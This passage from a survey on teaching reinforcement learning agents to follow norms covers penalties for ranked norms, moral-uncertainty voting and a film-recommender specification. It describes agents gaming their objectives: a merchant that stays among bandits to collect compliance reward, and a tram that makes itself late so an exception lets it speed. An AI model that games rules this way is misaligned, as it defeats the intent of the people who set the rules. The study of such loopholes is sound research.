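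Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms, because an agent complies with a norm whenever the norm doesn't apply. Neufeld and colleagues show this with a merchant who gathers wood and ore, sells them at a market and may be attacked by bandits on the way. Each resource earns 50 points when gathered and 100 when sold, and later points count 10% less per step. The norm forbids taking wood. The reward for each compliant step must be above 103 points to outweigh the profit from wood. But no reward that high works as intended, because above 60 points the merchant does better by staying among the bandits, which adds five steps to the run, and every step without taking wood earns the reward.

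Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalise violations instead. They also reset the automaton after a violation, so penalties stop once the violation ends and a new violation counts separately. In their main experiments, the merchant learned to obey three sets of norms.

- *A duty that follows a violation.* The merchant must avoid dangerous areas (penalty 5) and, if attacked in one, must give up its goods (penalty 120). When it had to cross the first dangerous area, it gave up its goods, and it then avoided the second area.
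- *An exception.* Taking wood has a penalty of 100, but a merchant who has no wood yet gets 100 points back. It took wood exactly once.
- *A deadline.* The merchant must reach the market before sunset (penalty 50). It took a shorter and less profitable route.

The first set has the same structure as the clinic's two obligations. The penalty is 0 for avoiding danger, 5 for entering and giving up the goods, and 125 for entering and keeping them. Because each norm has its own penalty, a merchant that has broken the first norm still has a reason to obey the second. The reset was also essential because, without it, the penalties would have continued after the first violation whether or not the merchant entered the second dangerous area, so it would have entered.

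Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaces this with a calculation. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. The resulting policy provably minimises violations of the highest-ranked norm first, then of the second highest, and so on. Violations further in the future count less. For the dangerous areas, the algorithm calculated penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half the hand-picked values.

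The calculation also settled a conflict between two norms, a sunset deadline and a ban on entering dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area, and a merchant that was told only to avoid danger wandered near home until time ran out. With the deadline ranked above the ban, it crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided the second. The deadline nevertheless got the smaller penalty, 15.5 against 57.5 for the ban. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't show how important a norm is, since the penalties only have to be large enough to make the right route the best one.

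Because the agent learns the value of each norm separately, a designer can suspend a norm or bring it back without retraining from scratch. In one test, permission to take wood a single time took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second. But the method needs a lot of computation. With the two conflicting norms, it took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, even on a small map.

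### Why strict priorities can be too strict

A strict ranking of norms can also stop an agent from acting at all. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip has some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage. In Neufeld's 2022 experiments, the agent with a strict ranking likewise stood still at the start of a larger maze, where it could not violate any norm.

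The 2026 version lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one. It scores each policy by

score / maximum score + Σ b^w × (share of possible violations avoided),

where w is the rank of the norm and b sets how strict the ranking is. With b = 10 and two norms of ranks 2 and 1, the weights are 100 and 10. A one-point rise in the percentage of violations of the higher norm then cancels a ten-point fall for the lower one. This amounts to an exchange rate between norms, so the designer again has to decide how much of one violation to accept for less of another. The algorithm searches for the penalties that lead to the best-scoring policy. Each search had 100 trials with five trained policies per trial, and the longest ones took roughly 2,500 hours of computing on a single processor core.

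The test used a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and neural network policies. One norm forbade eating ghosts. A conflicting norm of higher rank required Pac-Man to eat one before reaching 100 points. A contrary-to-duty norm required it to pause for a turn after eating a ghost.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that missed the deadline | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
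| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | n/a | 89% |
| Both conflicting norms | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| Both conflicting norms | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| All three norms | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

Under the conflicting norms, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost, and PPO came close. With the third norm added, PPO failed to pause in only about three games in a thousand. DQN mostly obeyed the lower-priority norm instead of the higher-priority one, and it lost most of its games. On the plain ban, Neufeld and colleagues report 0.005 violations per game with PPO, compared with 0.06 and 0.19 for two earlier methods, though their method used more training data.

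These agents received a list of game features, such as the positions of the ghosts. Agents that learned from images of the screen could follow each norm on its own, but none learned to handle the conflict. The penalty for missing the deadline comes long after the decisions that caused it, so the two are hard to connect when another penalty discourages eating ghosts at all.

### Keeping the norm out of the reward

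*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) keeps the norm as a separate constraint instead of turning it into penalties. Its example is a home care robot that earns reward for finishing its tasks quickly. Under social rules, breakfast usually follows the shower, and medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. Makarova and Abbas argue that a single reward that balances all this is hard to design correctly. Earlier research proved that step-by-step rewards cannot express some requirements in temporal logic.

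In this method, a norm sets a minimum probability. For example, the agent ought to have at least an 85% chance of reaching a goal without entering a hazard. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets this requirement. It then goes through the states one at a time, discards actions that would bring the probability below the minimum, and switches to the most rewarding action that remains. It stops when no single change would improve the policy.

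The final policy always satisfies the norm, but it may not be the best permitted policy, because some improvements require changes in two states at once. In Makarova and Abbas's tests, the algorithm found the best permitted policy on a four-state problem but got stuck on a six-state one. Randomly changing actions helped it escape, but on the harder of two tasks it reached the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. Unlike a bandit learner, the algorithm also needs to know the probability of every outcome.

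### Arranging for a norm not to apply

An agent that influences its own situation can also influence which norms apply to it. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance and noticed it while testing the system described in the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In that system, artificial advisors represent parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. The advisors argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a reinforcement learner takes the outcome into account.

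A learner can create the situation in which an exception to a rule applies, as people sometimes do. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because dog owners were allowed outside for walks. In one of Alcaraz's examples, an automated tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late, so it waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds. If the tram carries 40 passengers by leaving on time and 50 by waiting, a learner that maximises passengers without violations will wait, because speeding while late does not count as a violation. Every situation is judged correctly, but the tram has made itself late. This loophole could not arise in a contextual bandit, because the learner has no influence on whether it is late.

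Alcaraz considers it legitimate for an agent to use an exception if the agent has no way of reaching its goal that complies with the norm, and if the exception either was caused by something outside the agent's control or arose while the agent was properly pursuing another goal. The agent is responsible for an exception if another available action would have made it less likely.

Alcaraz ranks the learner's aims to discourage avoidance. The simplest version first minimises violations, then minimises the use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximises reward. Alcaraz compared three versions with a learner that only maximises reward, on six small test cases.

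| Method | Cases with the desired behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | 1 of 6 |
| Simplest ranking | 4 of 6 |
| Ranking that also prefers fully compliant routes to a goal | 5 of 6 |
| Ranking that also accepts exceptions arising from another goal | 6 of 6 |

The last two versions differ on a household that can buy electricity from the national grid only after using less than its best share of a common pool. Alcaraz thinks the household may then buy if it used less in order to share with its neighbours, but only the last version allows this.

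The cases are tiny, contain no chance events and were built around the definition, so they show that the rankings implement the definition but not that the definition suits real laws. Lawmakers sometimes want people to qualify for an exception, as when they exempt electric cars from a toll. Under Alcaraz's definition, buying an electric car to avoid the toll would be norm avoidance. Alcaraz accepts that people have a right to use exceptions this way but argues that artificial agents have no such right and should meet a higher standard. The method also doesn't cover agents that create exceptions for one another.

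### Written rules or learned rules

Most of the experiments above start with written norms and learn only how to act under them. The main argument for writing norms down is that people can read, check and change them. The merchant followed the new permission as soon as it came into force, and anyone can see from its rules why it took the wood. Written rules can also specify what to do in situations that have never occurred, including after a violation.

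The usual objection is that somebody has to write every rule and connect it to what the agent observes. In the Pac-Man experiments, the program that detects violations always has correct information about which ghost Pac-Man has eaten. Neufeld and colleagues warn that if a program had to recognise such facts from images, its mistakes would lead to undeserved or missing penalties. Written exceptions also make norm avoidance possible.

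One reason to learn norms from people's behaviour or judgements is that many norms are unwritten and vary between cultures and situations. Learning also works better in large and uncertain environments, where it is often unclear which rule an action would break. Alcaraz adds that learning from good examples should protect against norm avoidance, since an agent that never sees anyone exploit a loophole has no example to copy.

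Alcaraz objects that nobody can be sure what such a system has learned or which norm it will favour in a conflict. The data may be incomplete or biased, and people don't hold machines to the same moral standards as humans, so human behaviour may be the wrong model. Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when another duty has been broken, are also hard to learn from examples, because the learner can discover them only from demonstrators who have broken that other duty. For example, a clinic that sees every patient on time never shows that it would phone a patient it had missed.

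Alcaraz also tries a combination, an algorithm that learns exceptions from past decisions and presents them as a readable graph of arguments. One test used 200 human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable accidents with self-driving cars. The learned graph predicted 98.4% of the choices in the test set. In one case, the car could spare either two people who were crossing legally or five who were crossing illegally. Under the graph, the car spares the two, because they were crossing legally and both outcomes involved the same number of children. Someone who thinks the number of lives should matter more can find the argument that decided the case and remove it.

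## What must a formalism for learned or normative limits specify?

A guarantee that a learner follows a rule means little until the designer has said exactly what counts as following it, whether people wrote the rule down or the learner inferred it from their behaviour. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning and found that most papers don't state explicitly which ethical standard the agent should meet. Few research groups share test settings, so researchers generally compare their methods only with ones that ignore ethics.

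A model of a learned or normative limit has to answer seven questions.

1. Does the limit apply to each action, to the probability of an action, to an average or to a whole history?
2. What evidence reveals the limit, and at what price?
3. What may the learner do before it has any evidence?
4. What counts as a violation, and how does the model measure it?
5. Which comparator sets the standard for regret?
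6. What should the learner do when every option breaks a rule?
7. Who may change the rule, and what happens to the old evidence?

Very small examples show why each answer matters.

### What the limit applies to

Suppose a parent tells a film app to show a child at most one frightening film a week. A ban on particular films can't express this, because a film that is acceptable on Monday becomes forbidden on Tuesday if the child has already seen a frightening one. A limit on the average allows seven frightening films in seven days if none follow for six weeks. A limit on probability lets the app show a frightening film each day with probability 1/7, which averages one a week, but about 26% of weeks would contain two or more. Whether the rule allows a film depends on what the app has already shown that week, so the app has to keep a record.

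*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) excludes random policies from its model, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness may be unacceptable in ethical decisions. Many bandit algorithms need to randomize to explore or to use a budget fully, so a designer who shares the ethical objection can't use them.

### Evidence and its price

A learner also needs some evidence that depends on the rule. Suppose arm A has an expected reward of 0.9 and arm B has 0.6. B is always allowed, but A is allowed in one world and forbidden in the other. Rewards are the same in both worlds, and nothing else reveals the rule.

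The learner's observations don't depend on which world it is in, so it plays A equally often in both, on average. If it plays A in n of T rounds, it has

- n violations if A is forbidden
- a regret of 0.3(T − n) if A is allowed.

If the learner chooses A in at least half of the T rounds, it commits at least T/2 violations when A is forbidden. If it chooses A less often, its regret exceeds 0.15T when A is allowed. The best compromise is to choose A in about 23% of rounds, which makes the two numbers equal. Over 10,000 rounds, this means about 2,300 violations if A is forbidden, or a regret of about 2,300 if it is allowed, and both numbers grow in proportion to T. No algorithm can avoid this, however much it learns about rewards. But if the learner can give up 0.2 in reward for one truthful answer about whether A is allowed, that is all it loses in either case, however long the run.

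Partial monitoring is the general theory of such problems, in which the learner's feedback may not include the reward or loss of the chosen action. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) describes four classes of problem, called trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. The lowest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds is zero in trivial problems, of order √T in easy ones, T^(2/3) in hard ones and T in hopeless ones. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the last three are 1,000, 10,000 and a million. The two-world problem is in the hopeless class. According to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025), the same classification holds when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, provided losses and observations are linear in the actions' features.

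The loss a learner must incur to get feedback can decide whether a problem is easy or hard. In an example from *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), a learner sorts emails into spam and not spam. It can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c but gives useful feedback. If c is more than 1/2, regret is of order T^(2/3). Guessing at random loses only 1/2 on average, so the learner then has no reason to answer "don't know" except to get feedback. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) shows more generally that regret of order √T is possible if the loss incurred to gain information shrinks as the learner's estimates improve. If that loss stays fixed in each round, the worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3). A fixed loss does little harm when one truthful answer is enough, but it adds up when answers are noisy and the learner has to ask repeatedly.

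### Before the first answer

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) discusses a deliberately absurd example by Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It earns 1 for baking if baking is ethical, and 3 for killing if killing is ethical. The agent can ask a companion which is ethical before acting, and Abel and colleagues show that this is the best policy.

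That conclusion depends on how much reward the agent loses by asking. If both possibilities are equally likely and the wrong choice gives no reward, the average reward is 2 for asking first, 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once. If asking reduced the reward by more than 0.5, the agent would maximise its expected reward by killing without asking. The model therefore has to rule out some actions until there is evidence that they are permitted.

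*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) describes a logic with two kinds of permission. Weak permission allows any action that no rule prohibits, while strong permission allows only actions that a rule explicitly permits. Suppose the film app has 1,000 unrelated films, and the parent would forbid 30 of them. With weak permission, the app may show all 30 before it learns the rule from the parent's objections. With strong permission, it shows none of the 30, but it withholds each of the 970 acceptable films until the parent approves it. Strong permission also requires at least one action permitted from the start, such as recommending nothing.

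### Violations and the comparator

If one app shows ten films that each exceed the parent's limit on violence by 0.1, and another shows a single film that exceeds it by 1, the total excess is the same, but the first app has ten times as many violations.

Knoks and Slavkovik point out that right and wrong don't come in degrees, whereas good and bad do. On this view, a count of violations suits a prohibition, while the size of the excess suits a limit on harm. They also treat morality, law and self-interest as separate standards, since an act can be legally right and morally wrong. Adding legal and moral violations into one total hides this difference, so each standard needs its own measure.

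A formalism must specify what information the comparator has. In the two-world problem, always playing B has a regret of 0.3T if A is allowed and the comparator has that information. If the comparator must be safe in both worlds, it also plays B, and regret is zero. The second comparator is a fairer standard for a learner with no evidence, but regret against it leaves out the reward lost because that evidence is missing.

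### When every option breaks a rule

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) let an agent that can't satisfy all its values set some aside until it can satisfy the rest. Setting aside as few as possible doesn't always determine which ones to set aside. If a robot can avoid killing a human or avoid leaving a door open, but not both, each option gives up one value.

Grandi and colleagues therefore rank the values strictly, as Neufeld and colleagues do with norms. The ranking also includes the agent's own goals, which the designer can place below safety so that a delivery robot doesn't put its delivery first.

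A rule that is overridden may still matter afterwards. In an example that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. This is the right choice, but the person should still apologise because of the promise. The model has to represent duties that arise in this way, such as the clinic's duty to phone a patient it has missed.

### When the rule changes

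Rossi and Mattei ask how a deployed system can keep up with changing ethical principles. A learner that obeys a ban can't discover from its own actions that the ban has ended. Suppose action A is forbidden for 5,000 rounds and allowed for the next 5,000, and that avoiding A once it is allowed loses 0.3 units of reward per round. A learner that never checks whether the ban still holds loses 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 units. If it checks every 100 rounds and each check reduces its reward by 0.2, it loses 20 units to checking over the 10,000 rounds and at most about 30 more before it detects the change.

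If A is allowed at first and then forbidden, the same schedule can lead to up to 100 violations before the next question. Regular questions are therefore a reasonable way to discover new permissions, but the overseer should announce new bans. The model must also specify who counts as the overseer, since a child who wants to see a film has a reason to report that the rule has changed.

### When the ethical standard itself is uncertain

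No one can settle which ethical theory is correct the way a parent can settle any doubt about their own rule. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider an agent that has to act without knowing which one is correct. Each theory scores every action, and the designer gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is right. The simplest method is to add up the scores, weighted by credence.

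Suppose a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Utilitarianism judges actions by total well-being, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −5. A deontological theory judges actions by rules. The one here counts only harm that the agent causes, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0. If the agent weights each theory's scores by its credence in that theory, it diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by ten doesn't change how utilitarianism ranks the options, but it lowers the threshold to 2.4%. The theories have no common unit, so nothing determines which threshold is correct.

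Ecoffet and Lehman therefore propose two voting methods. In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and uses a fixed budget of votes to get the best result for that theory. Votes count in proportion to credence. If there is only one decision, each learner puts its whole budget on the option its theory ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins even when much more is at stake for the other. An option that no theory ranks highest never wins, even if it is a good compromise.

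Variance voting avoids strategic voting by rescaling each theory's scores to the same variance and adding them up, weighted by the credence in each theory. In the next example, the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, and there are two people on the side track.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
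| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

If the agent always faces exactly this choice, the two sets of scores already have the same variance. Variance voting picks the compromise, diverting the trolley, for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%.

A weakness of variance voting is that adding an option ranked last by every theory can change the result. In the original problem, with one person on the side track and always five on the main track, the agent diverts if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Adding a "doomsday" action with a utilitarian score of −300 and a deontological score of −10 raises this threshold to 89%, even though the action is the worst option under both theories. The action increases the variance of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological scores, so rescaling shrinks the utilitarian difference between the other two options. Some flaw of this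 kind is unavoidable because, by Arrow's theorem, a deterministic voting method that respects unanimous rankings and ignores irrelevant options must follow a single theory in every choice.

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences in moral theories vary with the situation and the action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a room with an unconscious patient or a room with insulin that many people will need if a military blockade continues. The robot starts with a credence of 60% in utilitarianism and 40% in a rule to help people in immediate danger. It has too little time to predict reliably whether the blockade will continue, so Szabo and Modgil cut the weight of utilitarianism by a factor of ten for the action of saving the insulin. After rescaling, the robot's credence in utilitarianism is 13% for that action and still 60% for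 saving the patient.

Using different weights for different actions can reverse a ranking on which all the theories agree. In another version, under one theory, the insulin room scores 1 and the patient's room 0, and under another they score 4 and 3. The insulin room scores higher under both. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room, the totals are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

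A simpler solution is to treat doubt about the blockade as doubt about the facts. The robot can lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save and leave the credences unchanged. A weighted sum then never overturns a unanimous ranking. This wouldn't cover some of Szabo and Modgil's cases, such as emergencies that the people who wrote a rule didn't foresee.

Kolker and colleagues let the people responsible for a system rank the moral theories instead. In their example, Hal has lost his insulin and can wait two hours for a delivery or steal some from his neighbour Carla. Waiting gives him a 16% chance of survival. Stealing raises it to 75% but gives Carla a 25% chance of dying. Hal steals if utilitarianism ranks above a ban on stealing, and waits if the ban ranks higher. If the two rank equally, the planner picks the policy least likely to lead to an outcome where, by either theory,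 another policy was foreseeably better. This method always returns a policy. Kolker and colleagues note that an earlier framework, which treats a moral principle as a strict constraint, may find no acceptable one.

Ordinary experience reduces uncertainty about a cost but not about which moral theory is right. A doctor knows the mean of a side effect much more precisely after 400 readings, but a 60% credence in utilitarianism is still 60% after 400 decisions, because no outcome shows which theory is right. In Ecoffet and Lehman's model, the designer sets the credences and can change them later without retraining the agent, if it was trained with many different credences.

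The two-world argument therefore applies here too. If A is wrong under one theory and acceptable under another, no learner can guarantee both low regret and few violations by the standard of the correct theory. A guarantee becomes possible if the model defines "permitted" by something observable, such as the verdicts of a named overseer. Someone must then decide whose verdicts count, which Rossi and Mattei also leave open.

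### Limits of computation

Even a learner that knows the facts and the rules may not have time to work out what to do. Stenseke surveys how hard ethical decision problems are for computers. If the effects of actions depend on one another, finding the best combination of 30 actions can mean comparing about a billion sets. Planning a fixed number of steps with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete, so probably no fast method solves every case. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Restless bandits, whose arms change even when the learner isn't playing them, are at least as hard as any PSPACE problem.

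Richer languages for rules are also harder to compute with. One deontic logic about what agents bring about is undecidable. Reasoning in the logic with weak and strong permission is fast, but that logic can express only simple statements. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. These results concern the worst case, however, so they don't rule out a program that performs well on the cases it encounters.

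Reaching agreement about a task can take too long as well. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, bounds the number of messages that a person and an AI system need before their estimates of a task's value almost agree. For one task, the bound is of order

D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states, ε the permitted disagreement and δ the permitted probability of failure. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But 30 yes-or-no features already give about a billion states, and the bound applies even to parties with unlimited computing power. Designers can make such problems manageable by assuming that the rule has a simple form.

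### A complete specification for a film recommender

Suppose an app recommends one film to a child each evening. The reward is 1 if the child watches the film to the end and 0 otherwise. Every film has one or more of 20 genres. The designer assumes that the parent bans some genres and that a film is forbidden if any of its genres is banned. The designer specifies the problem by answering the seven questions in order.

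1. The limit applies to every recommendation separately.
2. Once an evening, before making a recommendation, the app may ask the parent whether the child can watch a particular film. Each question costs 0.5, and the parent answers truthfully.
3. At the start, only films whose sole genre is animation are permitted. Any other film is forbidden until the parent's answers show that all its genres are allowed.
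4. A violation is the recommendation of a forbidden film. The app counts violations, and the target is zero.
5. The comparator knows the banned genres and how likely the child is to finish each film. It recommends the best permitted film every evening and never has to ask.
6. If no permitted film is available, the app recommends nothing and earns 0.
7. Only the parent's account can change the rule. The parent announces each change, which takes effect at once, and the app keeps its answers about all other genres.

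To learn the rule, the app asks about films that have exactly one genre it is unsure of and no banned ones, so each answer shows whether that genre is allowed. If the library contains a suitable film for each genre, 19 questions reveal the whole rule and add 9.5 to regret. The app may also miss better films on those 19 evenings, which adds at most 1 per evening. Learning the rule therefore adds at most 28.5 to regret, however long the child uses the app, and causes no violations. Learning the child's tastes adds further regret, as in an ordinary bandit.

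The low number of questions depends on the assumption about genres. Without it, the parent might have to judge more than a million combinations separately. But if the parent allows war documentaries and not war dramas, the app will recommend the dramas too once the parent approves a documentary.

The guarantee also fails if the parent makes mistakes. If 5% of answers are wrong, the app will misjudge about one genre on average. Asking three times about each genre and following the majority reduces this to about 0.14 genres, but it takes 57 questions. Repeating questions helps this much only if the mistakes are independent, but a parent who misunderstands a genre may give the same wrong answer every time.

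### How the main formalisms compare

The next table compares the main formalisms on the same seven questions. Many bandit models assume that some permitted action always exists and that the rule never changes, so they are of little use when rules conflict or people revise them.

| Formalism | What the limit applies to | Evidence about the limit | Permitted at the start | Measure of violations | Comparator | If nothing complies | Changes to the rule |
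|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits with knapsacks | Total use of each resource | Budgets known, use observed | Any arm | None, since the run stops | Best policy within the budgets | Skip the round | Not covered |
| Safe linear bandits | Mean cost of each action | Noisy cost readings | A known safe action | None, with high probability | Best permitted action | Ruled out by assumption | Not covered |
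| Bandits with long-term constraints | Total cost | Cost of the chosen arm | Any arm | Net or positive excess | Best fixed or changing mix | Usually ruled out by assumption | Covered, with weaker bounds |
| Fairness auditors | Differences in treatment | Flagged pairs of people | Equal treatment | Number of unfair pairs or rounds | Best fair policy | Cannot happen, since equal treatment complies | Covered in some versions |
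| Behaviour constrained bandits | Each action, through a weighted score | Teacher's verdicts before deployment | Any arm | Count, in experiments only | Policy without the rule, or one that weighs it against reward | Play the arm with the highest score | Not covered after teaching |
| Mentors | Risk of catastrophe over the run | Mentor's action, on request | Asking the mentor | Lost chance of avoiding catastrophe | The mentor | Ask the mentor | Not covered |
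| Safe RLHF | Average cost of responses | Human labels between runs | Any response in training | Average excess | No regret guarantee | Not covered | New labels and retraining |
| Ranked norms with penalties | Actions and histories | Written rules | Anything not forbidden | Separate total for each norm | Fewest violations, by rank | Lower-ranked norm gives way | Designer can suspend or restore a norm |
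| Voting between ethical theories | No fixed limit | Credences from the designer | Any action | None | None | Choose the highest weighted score | Designer can change credences |
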